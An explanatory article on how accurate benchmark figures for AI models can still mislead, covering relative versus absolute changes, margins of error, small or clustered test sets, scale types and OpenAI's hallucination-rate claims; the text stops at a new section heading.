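# Misleading Arithmetic in Public Comparisons of AI Model Capabilities

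## How test results become public claims

Developers, researchers and governments test artificial intelligence (AI) models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most public statements about how capable a language model is, or how far it leads a rival, rest on benchmark scores. The companies that build the models publish scores in announcements and technical reports, independent testers publish others, and journalists and policymakers repeat both. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

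A published comparison can mislead readers about how two models differ even when every number in it is correct. Following a result from the test run to the headline shows how this happens.

### From a test run to a headline

Suppose a company tests an older model, A, and a new one, B, on the same 200 questions. For each question, a program sends the model a prompt and collects the answer. The company has to choose the wording of the prompt, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), and the number of attempts per question. It also has to choose the harness, the software around the model during the test, which can shift scores considerably. In this example each model gets one attempt per question, but some tests count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

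Settings such as the prompt and temperature vary even on tests with a simple format. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. All four used different prompts, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much between repeat runs with the same settings.

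Testers then score the model's answers. A program picks out the letter chosen in multiple-choice questions and runs tests on code, while a second language model often grades open-ended answers. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, tells testers to check a sample of automated grades against human judgement. Some scores also leave out tasks that never ran. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 67% and 71% on the full set, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved.

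Averaging then turns the 200 marks into one score, the share of questions answered correctly. The error rate is 100% minus the score. Model A answers 160 questions correctly, for a score of 80% and an error rate of 20%. Model B answers 180 correctly, for a score of 90% and an error rate of 10%.

Published results often omit details of how a test was run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models. One was the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. That figure traces back to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where it was the model's accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the benchmark. Across the collection, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the measurement. For 98.2% of the pairs of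 model and benchmark, only one party had reported any score, so readers usually can't check it against anyone else's.

Finally, whoever writes the announcement chooses what to compare the new score with (the previous model, a competitor, or human experts) and how to word the difference.

### Four accurate descriptions of one result

Say the company sets B beside A. It can then describe the result in at least four ways.

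| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in score | 90% − 80% | 10 percentage points |
| Relative change in score | (90 − 80) ÷ 80 | 12.5% higher |
| Relative change in error rate | (10 − 20) ÷ 20 | 50% fewer errors |
| Change in odds | (90 ÷ 10) ÷ (80 ÷ 20) | from 4 to 9, or 2.25 times |

Suppose model A scores 80% on a test and model B scores 90%. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a difference of 10 percentage points. A relative change divides that difference by the starting value, so B's score is 12.5% higher than A's, while its error rate is 50% lower, at 10% instead of 20%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so A succeeds four times for every failure and B succeeds nine times.

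All four descriptions are correct, and they suit different readers. Someone who has to find and repair the model's mistakes has half as many to deal with. Someone who is paid per completed task completes 12.5% more of them. Odds are the least familiar measure, but unlike the relative changes, they change by the same factor whether one counts successes or failures. Here the odds of success rise by a factor of 2.25, and the odds of failure fall by the same factor.

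The blog post *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance* opens with this pair of scores and says that the 90% system is "twice as good", not 10% better. It is right that calling a ten-point gap "10% better" is an arithmetic error, since a score 10% higher than 80% would be 88%. But "twice as good" treats one of the four descriptions as a judgment of the whole system, and the data give no reason to prefer that description to the others. The post acknowledges that relative figures quickly become unreliable. An error rate that falls from 40% to 20% and one that falls from 2% to 1% have both halved, though users would notice the first change far more. The post recommends publishing the raw scores along with the relative change. This is surely sound, because readers can work out the whole table from 80% and 90% but can't recover either score from "half the errors".

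### Chance variation

So far the two scores have passed for exact quantities. They are not. Another 200 questions of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores, and so, very often, would a second run on the same questions. The advice to report this uncertainty is old in other sciences. For language models its usual source is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at the AI company Anthropic. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a measured score, is then

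√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. For model A this is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. For model B it is 2.1 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score makes a 95% confidence interval: a range which, over many repetitions of the test, would contain the true value 95% of the time.

The comparison needs its own standard error. If one treats the two runs as independent, this is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 3.5 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±7 points, so B's lead is 10 points give or take 7. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole lead, but a true gap of 4 points would fit the data, as would one of 16. The other descriptions of the lead are also uncertain. By the standard formulas for ratios, the 95% interval for "50% fewer errors" runs from about 18% to about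 70% fewer, and the interval for the 2.25-fold rise in the odds runs from 1.3-fold to 4-fold.

The right margin depends on what the claim is about. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced a statistical guide in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The margin for benchmark accuracy is narrower because the only source of chance is the model's inconsistency from run to run. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Public claims nearly always need the wider margin, because few people outside a laboratory care about performance on 200 particular questions.

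Miller shows how counting wins can mislead, using two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH. Dreadnought wins two of the three, but only Galleon's lead, the smallest, is not easily explained by chance, because MATH has 5,000 questions. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the 95% interval for that gap runs from 7.2 points in Dreadnought's favour to 1.0 in Galleon's. The MGSM gap is also within its margin of error.

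### Comparing the models question by question

Treating the two runs as independent wastes information, because A and B answered the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that the second student is better.

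The margin of error on the gap between the two models depends on how often they disagree. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only about 4 of the 200 questions, and exactly one would fail on 52. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Suppose both fail on 13, A alone fails on 27 and B alone on 7. A still fails on 40 questions and B on 20, but they now disagree on only 34. If each question scores +1 where only B is right, −1 where only A is right and 0 otherwise, the variance of the scores is 34/200 − 0.1², or 0.16. The standard error is therefore √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points. This gives a margin of ±5.5 points, compared with ±7 when the failures are treated as independent.

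Those counts are typical. Wang measured the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks it is close to the standard error of a single model, which is 2.8 points for A. On HumanEval, two models that score around 50% and are tested independently must differ by 11 points to reach conventional significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging several answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

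Pairing does not always help. Two models with quite different strengths could disagree more often than chance would predict, which would widen the margin. Pairing also requires the results for each question, so a reader who has only the two headline scores has to use the ±7 margin.

In a worked example, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This is the source of the much-repeated advice that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions. But the calculation uses a variance of 1/9, when the assumed correlation of 0.5 between the models implies 1/12. Correcting this reduces the answer to about 730. The example also assumes that each question yields an exact probability of success. With a single sampled answer per question, as in most published tests, the same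 formula and Miller's other assumptions give roughly 3,600. The figure of 1,000 is better read as a minimum for favourable conditions than as a guarantee.

### Small tests and related questions

The standard error formula rests on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. Many of the most demanding benchmarks provide few measurements. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point to a set of 15 competition mathematics problems and one of 75 machine-learning contests, and show how the formula fails on tests of this size. A model that answers all 20 questions on a test correctly gets a standard error of zero, which implies that it is certain to answer every further question correctly. If it answers 19 correctly, the upper end of its confidence interval is 105%, which is higher than any possible score.

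These absurd cases reflect a more general problem with the usual formula. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often the interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. For a single score, they recommend either a Bayesian calculation or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that stays between 0% and 100% and does not shrink to zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For model B's 180 out of 200, it runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, against 85.8% to 94.2% by the usual formula, so the choice hardly matters in the invented example. Bowyer and colleagues decline to give a number of questions above which the usual formula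 becomes safe.

A large test can have a related problem if its questions are not independent. Reading benchmarks include many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave. A similar correction in the invented example would widen the margin from ±7 points to ±21, making the ten-point gap very weak evidence of a real difference.

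Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more scores vary when test problems come from fewer sources. On school mathematics problems that a computer generates from templates, scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual confidence interval was about as wide in both cases, but with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, where drawing 40 tasks from just two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The number of questions reported with a score can therefore overstate how much evidence supports it.

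### When an accurate number misleads

Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) needed a definition of misleading statistics to rule on complaints about politicians. OSR's *A new definition* applies the term to accurate statements that convey something "the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support". In its example, interest rates fell from March to April but remained higher than in January. "Interest rates reduced from March to April" is correct, "Interest rates are falling" could mislead, and "Interest rates are at an all-time low" is wrong. OSR dropped an earlier idea of judging the speaker's intention, which is hard to establish and invites quarrels. It instead asks what a reasonable person would take the statement to mean.

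By the same test, a number in an AI comparison is misleading if it is accurate but leads a reasonable reader to a conclusion that the data do not support. "B made half as many errors as A on 200 questions" is correct, and "B scored 10% higher" is wrong. "B makes half as many errors", printed without the scores or the number of questions, is misleading because it can lead readers to expect half the errors in their own work, which the test did not show. It is misleading even if no one meant to deceive, and a careful writer can produce it by cutting a sentence to fit a headline.

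Fabrication and contamination are different faults from misleading arithmetic. A fabricated score is simply false. Contamination means the model was trained on the test questions, so its score, though real, overstates how well it would do on new ones. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping the test questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government scheme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Readers cannot correct for contamination by recalculating from the published figures, but if they have both scores and the number of questions, they can put "half the errors" into context with a few lines of arithmetic.

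## Three views of what a published score is for

An accurate number can also mislead, depending on what its reader wanted to know. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, describes a familiar argument about benchmarks. A policy researcher says that published scores certify almost nothing about whether a system is fit for a real setting. A machine-learning researcher replies that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress and that the field could not track its progress without them. Koyejo thinks both are right, and that neither persuades the other because they have different uses of the number in mind.

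Disputes over published comparisons often arise because people want scores for different purposes. Some want a score to show the most a system can do, while others want to compare systems on equal terms. Sceptics doubt that most scores can measure progress at all, and would use them only to rank models roughly.

### The most a system can do

Most people use a language model through a product, whose software gives the model instructions and tools and decides how much of a long conversation it can still see. AI developers therefore argue that a test should measure the model with such software. OpenAI makes this case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about a set of puzzle games on which it thought the official harness had held its model back. Benchmarks "rarely measure AI models in isolation", it writes, because every score also reflects someone's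 choice of settings, harness and prompts. If those choices are poor, the test measures a system that no customer uses.

OpenAI also recommends tests that use the settings from its own products. The advice is self-interested, but the reasoning is sound. A firm choosing between two coding assistants will run each one with its maker's software, so a test without that software does not measure the performance the firm wants to compare.

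People who test models for dangerous abilities want the highest attainable score for a different reason. If a test understates such an ability, the developer may release the model without safeguards, and someone with better prompts or more patience may discover the ability later. This is usually worse than overstating the ability, which leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls avoiding underestimates "a key priority" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

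Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. AISI lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research estimating that these techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times as much computation in training. On that estimate, a model tested with a single plain question could score no better than one trained with a fraction of its resources.

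The amount of computation allowed during the test also matters. Evaluators usually cap it by limiting the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the results of raising these caps on several benchmarks. On AISI's own suite of short cybersecurity tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. With a budget below 30 million, no model completed a longer simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI argues that if a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the reported figure is a lower bound on what the model can do. It wants evaluators to publish the whole curve of score against budget.

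A model that completes a task without cheating or a lucky guess has shown that it can do the task, but a failure may be the fault of the model or the test, and the evaluator has to decide which. If a bug cut off the instructions, the failure isn't evidence about the model's ability, and the evaluator can fix the bug and run the task again. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical concept and there is no obvious remedy, the failure should stand. The decision is harder when an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) checks its work so carefully that it uses up its budget. Telling it to hurry would let it finish this task but might make it fail others.

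These judgements expose the main weakness of seeking the best performance: the search has no natural end. Another week of work on the prompts might always have added a few points. An evaluator who adjusts the setup until the test score stops rising also fits it to those particular tasks, so careful testers make their adjustments on a separate set. The token budget is a further limit. On cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If a doubling adds 3 points, for example, then 15 more points take five doublings, or 32 times the budget. A bigger budget doesn't always help, either. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code.

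A developer's incentives also change with the kind of test. It gains from a high score in a product announcement, so it has a strong reason to elicit the model's abilities well. A low score is more convenient when the test is for dangerous abilities, and weak elicitation is an easy way to get one. Outsiders can't tell how hard the developer tried unless it describes the setup in detail.

### A comparison on equal terms

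Outsiders such as buyers, journalists and regulators have good reason to want a different kind of score. They rarely have the time or access to do their own elicitation. They need to know whether one model beats another, with some assurance that the difference comes from the models rather than from how they were tested.

Shared tests have a good record of settling such questions. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, opens with two examples. In 1987, the US defence research agency's first benchmark for turning speech into text showed that the most advanced AI could not outperform supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and set off the boom in deep learning. Both results went against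 the methods experts favoured, but researchers could hardly dismiss them because every system had been scored on the same test.

The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, has written this principle into its testing policy. It tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, so that none benefits from extra information or strategy. It keeps the test questions private and withholds tools such as code execution unless it has declared them. For its newest benchmark, it may run a model in two harnesses. One is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and the other lets the model use its maker's features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the first measures how models compare under the same conditions, while the second measures how well a model performs with the features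 designed for it. ARC Prize publishes and labels both results, which seems right because both are legitimate things to measure.

Two models' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if only one model had a calculator. The creators of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not obscure its reasoning, but another tester might not. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program then works out, so that no model needs a calculator.

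Readers who want to compare models also need raw scores and a margin of error, but researchers seldom provide the margin. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Only 16.0% of those 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

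The review behind that figure ended with papers from 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it describes academic practice and not the announcements most people see. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentage is less firm than its decimal place suggests. The finding means that many comparisons appeared without the analysis a strong claim requires, but as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, it does not imply that every reported difference is noise.

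Miller's standard error assumes randomly drawn questions, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review used any random sampling, while 39.3% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to obtain. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score on them does not predict how a model will handle more difficult numbers. A margin of error calculated from those questions would not account for this problem.

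ARC Prize falls short of the full ideal. It scores a single run rather than averaging several, so its published figure depends partly on luck. Its policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, yet it lists costs of more than $17,000 for every GPT-6 Astra result on the semi-private question set. Equal treatment is expensive when some models use far more computation than others, and any fixed cap partly determines which models look good.

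Equal conditions during a test don't make up for unequal preparation. Language models train on vast collections of web text, and the tester usually doesn't know what each one has seen. Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns that exposure to data similar to the test skews comparisons and threatens even the ranking of models. Even when the questions are secret, one model may have had much more practice than another on questions of the same type. The book's abstract lists other common complaints, including that competition rewards gaming the test and that scores deceive people "especially when comparing humans and machines". Quanta Magazine quotes Hardt calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", but he thinks they can be repaired.

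### Scores without a natural unit

The sceptics' objection applies even when a tester does everything right, with good elicitation, equal settings and thousands of well-chosen questions. A score of 90% is higher than one of 80%, but it's not clear what the extra ten points measure.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of this problem in 1946, when he classified scales of measurement by the arithmetic they allow. Three of his scales matter here.

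- **An ordinal scale** gives only an order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. The step from corundum to diamond is far larger than the step from topaz to corundum, though each counts as 1.
- **An interval scale** has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A rise from 10°C to 20°C equals a rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, as the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68° and 50°, make plain.
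- **A ratio scale** has equal steps and a true zero. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, and remains so in feet.

A benchmark score belongs to two of these scale types at once, which causes much of the confusion. It is a ratio scale when treated as a count of questions answered, so it is correct to say that model B in the earlier example answered 12.5% more questions than model A. As a measure of ability, the same score is at best ordinal. B may be better at science than A, but "12.5% better at science" has no meaning until someone defines a unit of scientific ability.

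*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains why the unit is missing. An ability such as mathematical reasoning is a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as they could a person's height. Researchers must infer it from test results, and each test's designers decide how many questions to include at each level of difficulty.

Those decisions can determine how fast progress appears to be. Imagine three models released a year apart. The oldest can solve only easy problems, the next can solve easy and medium ones, and the newest can solve everything. Two laboratories each write a 200-question test.

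| Test | Oldest model | Next model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy, 80 medium, 20 hard | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 easy, 20 medium, 80 hard | 50% | 60% | 100% |

Gains fall from 40 points to 10 on the upper test and rise from 10 to 40 on the lower one. Both rows show the same models in the same order, and the whole difference comes from the mix of questions. Neither laboratory has done anything improper. A chart of either set of scores would bend sharply, but readers could learn nothing about AI from the bend.

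The order stayed the same in this example only because each model could do everything its predecessor could. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. Suppose two models both solve all the easy questions, but X solves 80% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, while Y solves 50% and 40%. X scores higher on the upper test, 83% to 74%, but Y scores higher on the lower one, 71% to 62%. A benchmark that covers several skills therefore gives a rough ranking, and two models with different strengths may have no single correct order.

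Combining many benchmarks helps if their distortions are independent, but they may well not be. Designers borrow one another's questions and tend to aim for a difficulty just beyond current models, so twenty benchmarks that show the same jump could amount to only a few separate pieces of evidence. Statistical methods can also place many models on a common scale, but the size of a step on that scale depends on the method's assumptions.

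Some measures have a natural unit. Elo ratings rank competitors by who beats whom, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one whether the players are rated 1,000 and 1,400 or 2,000 and 2,400. Differences in Elo are therefore meaningful, but ratios are not, because adding 500 to every rating would leave the odds unchanged. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. It is measured in minutes and hours, so a four-hour horizon is twice a two-hour one. Studies of uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it, can also use natural units, such as hours saved or tasks finished.

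A measure in a natural unit, such as hours, still depends on the test conditions. For the best current models on its short cyber tasks, AISI estimates a time horizon at an 80% success rate of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A model with twice the time horizon is also not necessarily twice as capable in any other sense.

The sceptics can overstate their case. If a benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of the work someone needs done, the share completed is a natural unit for that person, and a firm that pays by the task can use both the differences and the ratios between scores. Few benchmarks meet this condition. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. For the rest, the cautious reading is better, which means treating a score as a rough ranking, looking at which tasks a new model has begun to solve,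 and drawing no conclusions from the size of the jump.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about what a score is for, so a tester can satisfy more than one party by publishing several numbers. But whoever writes the headline has to choose on five points.

The three views differ on which change to quote. Anyone comparing models needs both raw scores, with a margin of error. An evaluator of dangerous abilities may care only whether the model has reached a worrying level. For that purpose, a rise from 0% to 5% can matter more than one from 80% to 90%. Sceptics think all of these figures describe the questions on the test and none measures progress.

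People disagree about the number of attempts in much the same way. An attacker who can try a break-in fifty times needs to succeed only once, so a risk evaluator has good reason to count any success. A patient asking a medical question usually gets one answer and can't tell whether the next would have been better. Someone comparing two models needs both to have had the same number of attempts.

How a model compares with people depends on which people are chosen. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and set its human baseline at the median number of moves among those who finished each level. AISI measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled human. A model could look superhuman by one standard and mediocre by the other. Only 32.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any comparison with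 people.

The three views conflict most over whether settings must match, because "the same conditions" can mean the same software for every model or an equally good setup for each. A shared harness may suit one company's models better than another's, but with separate harnesses, readers can't be sure how much of a lead comes from the model and how much from the engineers who prepared it for the test.

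The last point is whether a trend may be extended. A score that rises from 60% to 80% in a year cannot keep rising at that pace for two more years, because it cannot exceed 100%. The sceptics would not extend a line through such scores even over the range where it fits. Time horizons have no such ceiling, so they are more tempting to project, but their trend can depend on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found the trend in cyber time horizons about 60% steeper with the larger token budget than with the smaller one. If horizons doubled every five months with the smaller budget, they would double roughly every three months with the larger.

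## Relative changes quoted without their base

A change in a test result can be quoted in relative or absolute terms, and doctors argued over which to use long before AI developers faced the same choice. Doctors call the relative change in a risk the relative risk reduction, and the plain difference the absolute risk reduction. In *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues discuss the statement that mammography screening cuts the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%. The risk falls from four in 1,000 women to three in 1,000, an absolute reduction of one in 1,000.

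Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only "25%" may well think that screening saves a quarter of the women screened, and can't correct the mistake without the base rate of four in 1,000. If a disease killed 400 people in 1,000, the same 25% reduction would save 100.

In an experiment published in 1993, David Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to imagine having a serious disease and to choose between two medicines. The researchers described the same benefit for both, in relative terms for one medicine and in absolute terms for the other. About 57% of the patients chose the medicine described in relative terms, and about 15% chose the other. The choice was hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show what the same patients would have done with a real prescription.

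Gigerenzer has long criticized relative figures. In *Simple tools for understanding risks*, written for doctors, he and Edwards list relative risks among a few "particularly confusing" statistics. But Stacey Sheridan, a professor of medicine, told the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2008) that patients seem to do better with absolute and relative risk reductions than with other formats. Patients may find a relative figure easy enough to read, but they still need the base rate to work out what they stand to gain.

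### One improvement, two percentages

AI developers also quote relative changes in factual errors, or "hallucinations". When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it said the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. A claim is a single factual statement, and a long response can contain dozens. OpenAI gave no base rate for either figure. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, has no section on factual errors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* reprinted both percentages without base rates.

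The omission is odd, because OpenAI evidently knows the difference between relative and absolute changes. In the same announcement, it labelled a gain on BrowseComp, a test of web research, as "17%abs" (for absolute) and listed both scores, 65.8% and 82.7%.

How can a single improvement be both 33% and 18%? Suppose each claim has the same probability e of being false, and that one false claim makes no other more likely. A claim is then correct with probability 1 − e, and all n claims in a response are correct with probability (1 − e)^n. The probability that the response contains at least one error is therefore

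1 − (1 − e)^n

If an old model gets 5% of its claims wrong and a new one gets 3.35% wrong, the new model's error rate is 33% lower. These rates are invented because OpenAI published none. The table applies the formula to responses of different lengths.

| Claims per response | Old model: responses with an error | New model: responses with an error | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.35% | 33% |
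| 5 | 22.6% | 15.7% | 31% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 49.4% | 23% |
| 60 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 9% |

With 20 claims per response, the share of responses with an error falls from about 64% to 49%, a relative drop of 23%. This is a smaller relative drop than for individual claims because many of the responses with an error contain several, and correcting one of them still leaves the response with an error.

The published falls of 33% in false claims and 18% in responses containing an error are consistent with many different base rates. If errors were independent and responses stayed the same length, these figures would imply that roughly 80% of GPT-5.2's responses contained an error, against 65% of GPT-5.4's. But real errors cluster: a model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, the employer and the dates wrong together. The share of responses with errors falls about as much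 as the share of false claims if the new model avoids whole clusters, but hardly at all if it corrects only one error in each.

Responses can also change in length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than those of GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response, which is plausible under the formula. In the earlier example of 20 claims and a 5% error rate, cutting the error rate by 23% to 3.85% and raising the number of claims to 25 lowers the share of responses with an error only from 64.2% to 62.5%. The average response still contains about one false claim. Whether users are better off depends on whether they wanted the five extra claims.

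The phrase "23% more likely" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a 23% increase on anything higher would exceed 100%. If 80% were correct before, 98.4% would be correct now, and false claims would have fallen by 92%. If OpenAI meant 23% fewer false claims, the share of correct claims would have risen from 80% to only 84.6%. OpenAI does not specify in the text which it meant, and it gives the levels only in the accompanying chart.

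### Recalculating from published levels

OpenAI has sometimes published the absolute figures in full. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it tested prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and put a number on every bar of its chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For GPT-5.2, an appendix to *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the share of answers that were free of errors, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the error rate.

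| Comparison | What counts | Before | After | Difference | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 main | False claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | 3.3 points | 26% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 main | Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 9.0 points | 44% |
| o3 to GPT-5 thinking | False claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 8.2 points | 65% |
| o3 to GPT-5 thinking | Responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 17.2 points | 78% |
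| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, with search | Responses with an error | 8.8% | 6.1% | 2.7 points | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, no search | Responses with an error | 12.7% | 12.0% | 0.7 points | 5.5% |

In the GPT-5 rows, the error rate fell by a larger percentage for responses than for claims, which is impossible under the formula if responses stay the same length. This happened because the two rates count different errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes minor and major errors in the claim rate, but the response rate includes only responses with at least one major error. The larger fall for responses therefore suggests that major errors declined faster than minor ones, though heavier clustering of errors in the new models' responses could have contributed.

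Hallucination rates per claim and per response are easy to mix up. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter post *GPT-5 Is Here* gave GPT-5's hallucination rate as "26% smaller than GPT-4o (11.6% vs 20.6%)". The 26% is the reduction per claim, but the rates in brackets are per response, and the reduction there was 44%. The post made the same mistake with o3, pairing a 65% reduction with rates that imply 78%. Readers can catch both errors with simple arithmetic, but only because OpenAI had published the underlying rates.

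The error rates are uncertain because a language model did the grading. When people checked its verdicts on individual claims, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. Even so, disagreement on one claim in four is large compared with error rates of 12.7% and 4.5%. Grading errors can distort either the relative fall or the difference in percentage points. If the grader wrongly added 3 points to each model's error rate, the true rates would be 9.7% and 1.5%. The difference would still be 8.2 points, but the relative fall would be 85% instead of 65%. If the grader instead missed half of each model's errors, the relative fall would still be 65%, but the true difference would be twice as large.

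OpenAI's headline claim for GPT-5.2 was that responses with errors were "30%rel less common", with "rel" meaning relative. That was with search enabled. Without search, the relative fall was 5.5%, or seven fewer bad responses in 1,000. OpenAI did state that search was on, but a customer who runs the model without it would have to find the results in the appendix and calculate the difference. The "rel" label is useful, but OpenAI did not apply such labels consistently. In the same announcement, it called a rise from 59.1% to 68.4% on spreadsheet tasks "9.3% higher", although the gain was 9.3 percentage points, or 15.7%.

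OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as that announcement, was much more reserved. On prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, it rated GPT-5.2 Thinking "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. Both descriptions can be fair, because a fall of about 30% in errors is modest in percentage points when more than 90% of responses already had none.

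A relative change also depends on which predecessor is used as the base. The website AIgazine read the card's charts as showing major errors in 8.8% of GPT-5.1's responses, 5.8% of GPT-5.2's and 7.3% of those from the older GPT-5. If that reading is right, GPT-5.2 gave 34% fewer responses with major errors than GPT-5.1 but only 21% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5. Error rates also vary with the test, and GPT-5's was only 4.8% in OpenAI's chart from August.

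### Prompts that users had flagged

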